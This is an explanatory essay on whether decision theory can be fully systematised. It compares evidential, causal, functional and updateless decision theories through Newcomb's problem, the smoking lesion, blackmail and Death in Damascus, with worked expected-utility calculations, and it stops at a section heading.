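# Can decision theory be fully systematised, or is every stable decision procedure eventually broken?

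## What it would mean to systematise decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be certain what will follow from its choice. Most decision theorists accept some version of the idea that the agent should weigh how good each possible result would be by how likely it is. Systematising decision theory would mean turning that idea into a rule that gives the right answer every time, and theorists disagree about how to do this. Each rule proposed so far seems to fail on at least one problem, and nobody has settled whether every possible rule must.

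### One problem and its expected utilities

A decision problem consists of the acts open to the agent, the possible states of the world, an outcome for each pair of act and state, and the agent's beliefs and values. In the chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* of his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the everyday example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She wants to pass and also to have fun.

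| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | no fun: utility 1, probability 0.9 | no fun: utility −8, probability 0.1 |
| Doesn't study | fun: utility 5, probability 0.2 | fun: utility −2, probability 0.8 |

The utilities measure how much she wants each outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by their probabilities. For studying, that is 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1. For not studying, it is 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6. So she should study, though the margin is small.

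Her chance of passing depends on whether she studies, so it is a mistake to compare the two rows one column at a time, as if the result were already fixed. That comparison makes not studying look better, by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. Much of the difficulty in decision theory is in telling when this column-by-column reasoning is a mistake and when it is sound.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the best-known argument for taking an average, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose an agent can rank any two lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two further conditions. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Independence requires that the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what they have in common. An agent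 who meets all four conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility.

Unlike a lottery, an exam doesn't come with stated probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents who have to supply their own, but his version works properly only if the states are independent of the acts. To use it, the student would have to redraw her columns, perhaps as "would pass either way", "would pass only by studying" and so on. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version lets the probabilities vary with the act, as they do in the table above, so she can describe the problem as she sees it.

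### Four theories that share the average

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write expected utility in a form general enough to cover several rival theories at once. Slightly simplified, it is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the utility of an outcome. The rival theories multiply and add in the same way, but they differ on what it means to suppose an act, and so on which probabilities to use.

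Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. It uses ordinary conditional probability, P(a and o) divided by P(a):

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The "do" in its formula is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which means setting the act to a, recalculating whatever the act causes, and leaving everything else unchanged.

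EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(act = a)) × U(o)

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, keeps the intervention and moves it. The agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. With F for that output, given the agent's beliefs and observations:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o)

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Its agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations, a policy being a complete list of what to do after each thing one might observe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the calculation in words. With A for the agent's algorithm and π for a policy, it comes to:

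EU(π) = Σ P(o | do(A = π)) × U(o)

The agent picks the best π using the probabilities it had at the start, then does what π prescribes for what it has observed.

In the exam as described, all four theories recommend the same choice, because studying is linked to passing only by helping to cause it. Two changes to the story would make them disagree. Suppose first that studying is useless, and that some hidden trait makes certain students both study and pass, so that the figures 0.9 and 0.2 still describe who passes. An EDT agent studies if she knows nothing else about whether she has the trait, because studying would be evidence that she will pass. A CDT agent assigns the same chance of passing whether or not she studies, so not studying is better whatever that chance is. FDT and UDT agents don't study either, because the trait is not a forecast of anyone's decision. Now suppose instead that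 the examiner has already passed or failed each student based on a forecast of whether she would decide to study. EDT agents still study and CDT agents still don't, but FDT and UDT agents now study, because the forecast depends on the algorithm whose output they are supposing. This second version is related to Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about a predictor that started the dispute.

These formulas look more complete than they are. If the student's algorithm outputs "study", then supposing that it outputs something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood, such as that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general method for working out what would follow, and they consider the structure of these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent must suppose something impossible when it could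 instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a", which might be true or false. CDT has a milder version of the same problem. Its formula needs a causal map that represents the agent's act as a single point, but Soares and Fallenstein note that a real act arises from many neurons or transistors, with no obvious place to draw the boundary.

### Theories, procedures and heuristics

Each of the four formulas is a decision theory, a general rule for which acts are rational in a given problem. A decision procedure is the method an agent actually uses to reach a choice, and it may have little to do with any of these theories. The student could fill in the table and multiply, ask someone who sat the exam last year, or use a heuristic such as always studying the night before. A heuristic is a simple rule that ignores some information, and she keeps it because it has worked.

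The usual arguments for expected utility don't decide between these. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) examine arguments that an agent who breaks a given norm is disposed to end up certainly worse off than it could have been. Such arguments establish that observers must be able to model the agent's behaviour as if it came from some set of probabilities and utilities. They leave open whether the agent ever writes any down, and which probabilities they should be. A student who always studies the night before may fit the model without knowing about it.

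The formulas cannot be run in full in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the calculation is intractable for an agent with a realistic set of beliefs. One version of UDT, in which the agent searches for formal proofs of what each policy would lead to, needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, which practical heuristics could then approximate. They worry that someone who cannot say what the best decision would be in theory is probably not ready to build a machine that looks for it in practice.

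Someone also has to fill in a theory's table first, because the theory's rules don't formalise the problem. *Decision Theory FAQ* says that decision rules apply only to a problem that someone has already formalised.

### Four things "fully systematised" could mean

The least demanding reading is coverage, which means that the theory gives a verdict in every decision problem. Coverage alone is easy to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory" that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It always gives a verdict, but nobody should follow it. Yet serious theories have trouble with coverage. EDT can't assign a value to an act that the agent is certain not to perform, because calculating the conditional probability would mean dividing by zero. Some theorists allow only ratifiable choices, those that still look best once the agent supposes it is about to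 make them, and in some problems no choice is ratifiable. The standard example is Death in Damascus, in which a man wants to avoid Death, Death has predicted which city he will be in, and each city looks worse the more he leans towards it. Unforeseen situations also threaten coverage, because a decision table has no column for a possibility that nobody thought of.

A much stronger reading is that followers of the theory never do worse than followers of a rival. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) makes this precise by requiring that, in any fair problem, an agent who follows the theory ends up at least as well off as any other agent. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, and not on which theory led it there. Without this restriction, no theory could meet the standard, because a predictor could always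 reward agents for following a different theory, such as choosing the alphabetically first option, and fine everyone else.

Neither CDT nor EDT meets this standard if the measure is average winnings, since each beats the other in some well-known problem, and a person who switched between them cleverly could beat both. Whether winnings are the right measure is itself disputed, most fiercely over Newcomb's problem. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that "better outcomes for the agent" looks like a clear test only because everyday cases hide the choices one has to make in applying it. Skalse's recipe, which takes any decision theory and builds a problem where it loses, is the most direct attack on the standard itself. It is also harder to compare how well agents do when their very existence depends on how they decide.

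One might instead ask for a theory that meets every reasonable requirement at once, but the requirements may conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. You can have $2,400 whatever the draw, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure money. Now change both options so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. The choice is then between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and many of the same people switch to the gamble. This pattern violates Independence, because the only change is to tickets on which the two options always pay the same. So a principle that sounds right in the abstract conflicts with a pair of choices that many people continue to think sensible. One could avoid the conflict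 by counting "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" as a different and worse outcome than plain "nothing". But if redescribing outcomes is always allowed, no preference could ever break the rules, so they would be of little use as a standard.

A comment on the forum post *Splitting Decision Theories* describes another clash, between two properties that seem desirable in a decision theory. The first is that outcomes which can no longer happen make no difference to a choice. The second is reflective stability, meaning that an agent who follows the theory never has reason to replace it with another. The comment claims that these contradict each other, and a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein shows how. A blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and releases it only when confident that the agent will pay.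 Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since $100 million is the smaller loss. Before then, the same agent would choose to become one that refuses, because the blackmailer would not release the virus against such an agent. A UDT agent refuses from the start. But to keep refusing after it sees the virus, it has to give weight to an outcome in which the virus was never released, which it knows did not happen. CDT faces the same kind of problem when making a choice is itself evidence against that choice.

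On the last, practical reading, a systematic theory would be a procedure that someone can run and that learns to do well. Machine learning researchers measure this by regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what the best fixed option would have earned on the same sequence. They look for procedures whose average regret shrinks towards zero. Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt that such guarantees help much with the decisions they care most about. The guarantees assume that the learner sees how its choices turned out and can try again any number of times, but some mistakes are final. Trusting a method's track record also means believing that whatever made it work before still applies. Gut feeling, for example, may work well for judging people and badly for picking stocks. Sequences built to defeat a learner and repeated encounters with Newcomb's problem both test this practical reading,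 which is also the one that gives rules of thumb their best chance.

### Breaking somewhere and breaking eventually

A problem breaks a decision procedure if, when applied to it, the procedure gives no answer, contradicts itself, or does worse than an available rival. A pessimist could make the weak claim that every procedure has some problem that breaks it, or the strong claim that an agent who keeps applying any procedure without revising it will eventually face such a problem.

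The weak claim does not entail the strong one. For example, every six-digit combination lock has a number that opens it, but a stranger who tries one random number a day for thirty years makes only about 11,000 tries against a million possibilities, so the chance that the lock stays shut is about 99 per cent.

Even with unlimited time, a procedure may never meet the problem that would break it. Suppose it has a 1/4 chance of meeting that problem in the first year, a 1/9 chance in the second if it got through the first, then 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Although the risk never falls to zero, the chance of never meeting the problem is (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × …, which equals exactly one half.

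The strong claim requires a further premise about the agent's world. A risk that never drops below some fixed level would be enough, since even at 1 per cent a year the chance of escaping it indefinitely goes to zero. An opponent who studies the procedure and then picks the problem would also be enough. Skalse's argument, if it succeeds, supports the weak claim for decision theories but doesn't address how often anyone would run into the problems it describes. It does address patching, because if someone adds a clause to the theory that handles the losing problem correctly, the same method produces a new problem for the patched version.

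The weak claim is that every decision procedure fails on some possible problem. How much this matters depends on what we want from a system. One such failure refutes a theory that is supposed to give a verdict on every problem, or never to be outperformed on any. It does little harm to a procedure valued for doing well over a long run of ordinary problems.

### A standard of rightness or a method of choosing

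In ethics, Amanda Askell's *Act utilitarianism* (2017) makes a distinction that is useful here, between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Even if the right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing, it might be a bad idea to choose acts by calculating wellbeing. Few people would want their friends to be calculating how much moral good a conversation is producing. Askell thinks the calculation may be worthwhile for large decisions, such as where to give a great deal of money.

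Expected utility can serve as a method or as a standard. As a method, it may serve the student badly if she spends the evening before the exam estimating probabilities. It could still be the correct standard for which choice was rational for her. The objection that a theory is slow to compute therefore counts against it only as a method. Death in Damascus is a more serious problem, because the causal standard itself seems to condemn both available acts.

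A decision theory is not necessarily refuted when it does worse than a rival. Skalse considers the reply that a theory can recommend the right decision even in a problem where followers of another theory end up with more money, just as buying a lottery ticket is irrational even if the ticket wins. Skalse thinks this reply might work but sees a difficulty. In the problem at issue, the agent has all the information needed to work out what is in the boxes, so bad luck cannot explain the poorer result. It would also be odd to call the richer agent's choice wrong, so a defender would have to say that what is rational in a situation depends on which theory one already follows.

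Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation almost entirely. They expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, and CDT fails that test because an agent who follows it would rewrite itself, if it could, to handle future predictors differently. They ask the reader to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones so that they don't adopt the "correct" theory and end up poorer. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

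That position is coherent, and if it is right, many of the problems raised against CDT do not refute it. But this defends CDT only as a standard for judging choices, and an agent who knows they will face a predictor still has reason to decide by some other method.

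## Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The dispute over CDT began with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. Before leaving, she put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing.

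| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent taking one.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

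Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice the agent makes, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about the forecast, so she calculates:

EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

An EDT agent takes one box when 2,000,000p is more than 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, p, only has to be above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. With the 99 per cent accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The threshold is this low because the prizes are so unequal. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

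A CDT agent starts from the fact that the box is already full or already empty. Let q be her probability that it is full. Since her choice can't change the contents, she uses the same q for both acts:

EU(one box) = q × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the calculation, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even if the predictor has never been wrong. The same column-by-column reasoning was a mistake in the exam example because studying helped to cause the pass, but in Newcomb's problem the choice has no effect on which column the agent is in.

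James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, has a version of Newcomb's problem that makes the causal point harder to ignore (quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories*, 2018). A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid a million dollars into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Your balance is already set by Monday, so refusing the bill doesn't seem a sensible way to try to raise it.

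### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that some trait might make people prone to both. He was wrong about smoking, but philosophers kept the idea as a test for EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it. Smoking itself does no harm. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

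Suppose 99 per cent of smokers have the lesion and 99 per cent of non-smokers don't. The expected values are then the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor. For an EDT agent, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she refrains. She gives up a pleasure to get good news about a lesion she can't influence, which the philosopher David Lewis called managing the news. A CDT agent smokes, and this time most people think she is right.

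Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that an agent must treat the two problems alike. In each, something her act does not affect has already settled the larger outcome, and she decides only whether to take a smaller, certain benefit. On their view she can take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. If they are right, no consistent theory recommends taking one box and smoking.

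### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that the agent has ignored evidence she can feel. If the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, then someone who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is now 99 per cent whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000, or $11,000, and refraining is worth $10,000, so even by EDT's own standard she should smoke. This is called the "tickle" defence, after the sensation that reveals the lesion.

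There might be no such sensation, but Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a rational agent always has a substitute in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumed that whatever causes a rational agent to act must do so by giving her beliefs and desires that recommend the act. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, the act provides no further evidence about their cause.

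The tickle defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably bases the forecast on something about the agent's mind. An agent who knows her own mind would learn nothing more about the box from her choice, so EDT would recommend taking both boxes. The defence corrects EDT's advice in the smoking lesion by making it agree with CDT, but the same agreement in Newcomb's problem means that EDT agents miss out on the million.

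Brian Skyrms found that the defence might not even achieve that. Suppose an agent deliberates by leaning at each moment towards whichever act looks better by EDT's standard. One-boxing looks better as long as it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 she would give up. While she is undecided, the increase is much larger, and she leans towards one-boxing. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, she learns more about her own mind and the increase shrinks. When it falls below 0.001, she starts leaning towards two-boxing. So she can get stuck near one-boxing without ever fully deciding on it.

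Huttegger drops an assumption that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and so can describe plausible ways of deliberating that end in two-boxing. The claim is modest, since EDT and CDT can still disagree when someone expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

The smoking lesion is weaker evidence against EDT than its fame suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, but they call this problem "badly confused" and want philosophers to abandon it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the story's correlation between smoking and the lesion would not hold among people like the agent.

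They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. Once an EDT agent has read it, paying would prove that she has no termites and refusing would prove that she does, so she pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, and if she were someone who refuses, she would have them just as often and keep her money. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

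### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argue against CDT by asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers win $11,000. The argument is usually called "why ain'cha rich?", the title of a 1981 paper by Lewis, who was a two-boxer.

Joyce replies that the two groups had different options. Most one-boxers chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller amount, while most two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000 and took the larger. A two-boxer can envy the one-boxer's situation without thinking that the one-boxer chose well. When a one-boxer and a two-boxer face boxes with the same contents, the two-boxer always leaves with $1,000 more.

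CDT's defenders sometimes add that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene points out that this isn't quite true, because the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons and however rational they are. A two-boxer should simply accept that rational agents end up poorer here.

The success of EDT agents here doesn't carry over to other cases. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. An EDT agent who sees the million already knows it is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. The predictor foresees this, so both agents usually find the second box empty. A defender of a third theory, one that recommends leaving the $1,000, could therefore object that EDT and CDT agents both end up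 poorer.

Greene proposes using thought experiments to test decision theories the way a pharmacist tests drugs. The result depends on what we vary. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If we give agents different decision theories before the predictor examines them, those whose theories recommend one-boxing earn far more. In the smoking lesion, neither the act nor the theory affects who gets cancer, so smoking does better in both kinds of test. This removes the supposed need to treat the two problems alike.

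Greene thinks the test of whole theories is the better measure of rationality. It assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, and it counts only fair problems, just as a drug trial should exclude patients who were poisoned for taking the drug. Greene finds it odd that rationality should be a handicap among agents with equal goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. A causal decision theorist can consistently reply that a profitable disposition doesn't make the acts it produces rational, but this gives up the idea that rational people can expect to do better than irrational ones in the same circumstances.

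It is hard to turn the criterion of success into a decision rule. David Gauthier proposed following whatever plan was best at some earlier time, but the best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the prediction is made, and he doesn't say which time counts. Edward McClennen's agents keep to plans they have resolved on, but this doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor when the boxes are in front of her. Christopher Meacham's agents follow the strategy that looked best from their initial beliefs. To smoke in the lesion case, they must judge strategies by their causal effects, and then they need to know how likely it is, given no evidence, that the prediction hasn't happened yet. Greene finds none of these proposals entirely satisfactory and suspects that no decision theory does best in every suitable test. If that is right, judging theories by success won't identify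 one best theory for all problems either.

### A theory built to one-box and smoke

FDT avoids Meacham's difficulty because its agents consider what depends on their algorithm's output, whether or not the prediction has already happened. As in the two altered versions of the exam, a forecast depends on that output but a hidden trait does not, so an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

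They also argue that CDT agents already recognise the difference. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first, which takes effect before the prediction, is to take a single box. The second, which takes effect before any cancer develops, is to give up smoking. She would accept the first because it makes the million more likely, but decline the second because it wouldn't improve her chance of survival.

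FDT does better than both CDT and EDT in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying. She values her survival at $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents would see nothing to gain by paying. They know this about themselves in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. An FDT agent would pay, so she can honestly promise to and gets the ride.

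Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. In both, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if a good predictor expects her to give up $1,000 afterwards, when she could keep it. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the stories are told. An FDT agent who sees a full box compares the policies of leaving and taking the $1,000 in that situation. Leaving it has an expected value of $990,010, and taking it has one of $11,000, because the predictor would probably have left the box empty. So she leaves the $1,000.

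| Problem | EDT agent | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes both | Takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | Refrains, unless the tickle defence works | Smokes | Smokes |
| Termite letter | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one box |
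| Blackmail by a good predictor | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

### Schwarz's objections and the replies

The repair becomes controversial in the last two rows of the table. Schwarz, who reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, calls its recommendations in such cases "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

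The amounts matter more here than Schwarz's example suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens damage worth $1,000,000. If agents who pay always get blackmailed, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one in a thousand of those who refuse. With a demand of $1 and the same damage, the threshold is one in a million. FDT agents would therefore pay many blackmailers who are very good at prediction. But Schwarz's objection applies in full when the blackmailer predicts accurately enough, because FDT agents then refuse even if they know that he has made a mistake this time and they will be ruined.

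Schwarz also denies that FDT agents do better. Among people who are actually being blackmailed, those who pay do better than those who refuse, and among people looking at two transparent boxes, those who take both do better whether or not the second is full. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they face blackmail and how often they find a full box. An engineer who wants an agent to prosper over its lifetime should count those things, but Schwarz would build a CDT agent with different desires, such as enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in. That would deter blackmailers without changing the decision theory. His agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this hardly matters in a world like ours. He also raises an objection about an agent whose father followed FDT when deciding whether to have children.

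One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the situations in which FDT agents lose can't occur if the predictor is perfect, and are rarer than those in which they gain if it is imperfect. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thought a better test was how an agent does in each decision problem, however that problem arose. Another defender argued that the person reading the blackmail letter may exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that her decision determines whether she is real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real one. He admitted that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

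In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that FDT doesn't give a verdict even in Newcomb's problem. The predictor is unlikely to be running exactly the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent has to know what a similar but different algorithm would do if her own gave an output it can't give. Bentham's Bulldog denies that there is any fact about this. The agent could instead use how closely the two outputs correlate, but then she should refrain from smoking in the lesion case, because her own output is correlated with having the lesion.

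Defenders replied that an agent can sometimes prove the connection she needs. If she can show that translating a program into another language never changes its behaviour, then her cooperating implies that her translated twin cooperates too. This answers the objection for exact translations, but not for the usual story, in which a human predictor works from a rough impression of someone's character.

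Some people sympathetic to FDT now claim less for it. A commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* thinks the view at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute is that the right theory belongs to the same family as FDT, and that FDT is one formal version with known problems. EDT needed the tickle defence to handle the smoking lesion. FDT gets the lesion and the hitchhiker right, but it refuses to pay in some cases where paying would plainly help. Whether that refusal counts as a failure depends on intuitions that the two sides don't share.

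### Whether anyone could face Newcomb's problem

Perhaps Newcomb's problem breaks no decision procedure, because nobody could ever face it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie considered how a predictor could have built up a record of accurate predictions. She might use a trapdoor to remove the million after seeing the choice, or learn from earlier rounds with the same player. In either case, taking both boxes costs the player money, so everyone should take only one. If she hypnotises people into doing what she forecast, they have no decision to make. If her record is pure luck, they should take both. Mackie concluded that the situation as philosophers intend it "simply cannot occur". David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue similarly that the usual description fits two different games, each with a clear solution.

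José Luis Bermúdez reaches the same conclusion through the tickle defence. A person doesn't face the conflict between EDT and CDT unless she knows her own probabilities and utilities, and he argues that in every supposed real example this knowledge stops her act from being evidence about anything it doesn't cause.

These arguments are convincing about many of the examples, but they don't show that the problem is impossible. Suppose two copies of a deterministic computer program run on identical inputs, and each copy's only goal is to make money for itself. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, which Lewis had shown to be equivalent to Newcomb's problem. A CDT program defects, because defecting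 pays $1,000 more whatever the other copy does, and both copies end up with $1,000. The example needs no mysterious predictor, and the choices match because both copies run the same program on the same inputs. Bermúdez denies that a game with linked choices is still a prisoner's dilemma. He may be right about the name, but CDT and EDT still disagree about what to do.

The required accuracy is also low. A friend who guesses right 60 per cent of the time is well above the 50.05 per cent threshold, provided that the 60 per cent figure still holds given everything the agent knows about herself. The tickle defence gets its force from this condition, which may rule out most cases involving human beings.

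The missing details matter in another way for FDT, because its recommendation depends on the predictor's method and can't be worked out from her record alone. If she models the agent's reasoning, an FDT agent takes one box. If she only checks for a gene that two-boxers tend to have, the case is like the smoking lesion, and an FDT agent takes both boxes.

Newcomb's problem is still possible, so a theory meant to cover every decision problem has to deal with it. But it rarely arises in human life, which is a good reason not to expect an ordinary person's way of deciding to fail because of it.

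### Whether the theories answer the same question

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* gives another reason to doubt that any theory has been broken. It lists eight things that "this theory is better than that one" could mean. One is that the theory recommends the act that would pay more if a miracle overrode the agent's nature at the moment of choice. CDT wins on that reading, because the predictor could not have foreseen the miracle. Another is that people who choose as the theory recommends in fact do better, and on that reading EDT wins. A third concerns what kind of agent a programmer should build. On this view, asking which theory is correct is like asking which programming language is best, and nothing is left to dispute once someone says what they want the theory for.

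One commenter replied by comparing decision theory to chemistry. People who worked with metals, medicines and food once thought about materials in separate ways, and it might have seemed that no single account could be best. Then modern chemistry replaced them with a far better one. The commenter thinks decision theory has already made some progress of this kind and expects more. That hope is reasonable, but the comparison assumes that the rival decision theories describe a common subject, as the old theories of materials did, and the anti-realist denies this.

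*Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* describes the debate over FDT as an impasse. It proposes that theories like FDT, which developed on the forum LessWrong, are about what to commit to, while academic decision theory has a different aim. In the case of the transparent boxes, CDT's answer would then concern what someone should do with the boxes in front of her, and FDT's would concern what policy she should have adopted beforehand, so both could be correct.

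Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept this truce, since they think a correct theory should endorse its own use. If the anti-realist is right, there is no single theory of rational choice to complete, but each question could still have its own complete theory. Even that isn't guaranteed, because Greene settles on one question and still doubts that any theory always gives the best answer to it. And a person looking at two full boxes can't act on both answers, because she has to either take the $1,000 or leave it.

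## Choices that count against themselves

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes looks better to a CDT agent by $1,000 both before and after she decides. In other problems, CDT recommends an act but then recommends against it once she starts leaning towards it, because her leaning is evidence that a different act would be better.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper based the standard case on an old story. A man runs into Death in the market at Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides all night to Aleppo and hides in an alley, where he finds Death waiting. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

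Suppose you are the man. Death has already written down the city where he expects to find you, and he is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever city you choose. You value survival at 1,000 and dying at 0.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

Let d be your probability that Death will be in Damascus. Your choice can't move him, so CDT uses the same d for both acts:

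EU(Aleppo) = d × 1,000

EU(Damascus) = (1 − d) × 1,000

If d starts at 0.6, Aleppo is worth 600 and Damascus 400, so you prepare to leave for Aleppo. But the closer you come to leaving, the more confident you should be that Death foresaw it. Once you are sure you will go, d is 0.01, which makes Aleppo worth 10 and Damascus 990. You then decide to stay, but Damascus loses value in the same way as you become more confident of staying. An EDT agent values each city at 10, so she can go to either.

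It is also unclear where d should come from. Death's location matches yours, so a probability for where he is amounts to a probability for what you will do. *Tournament Decision Theory* reviews the dispute over such probabilities. Some philosophers hold that nobody can assign probabilities to her own acts while deliberating about them. If they are right, CDT has no value of d to use and gives no verdict. Others, including James Joyce, think these probabilities shouldn't settle what the agent ought to do, even if she has them. Someone who knows she is lazy expects to stay where she is, and so expects Death to be there. By CDT's standard this is an excellent reason to travel, yet she can overturn the evidence about her laziness just by choosing.

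### Ratifiable choices

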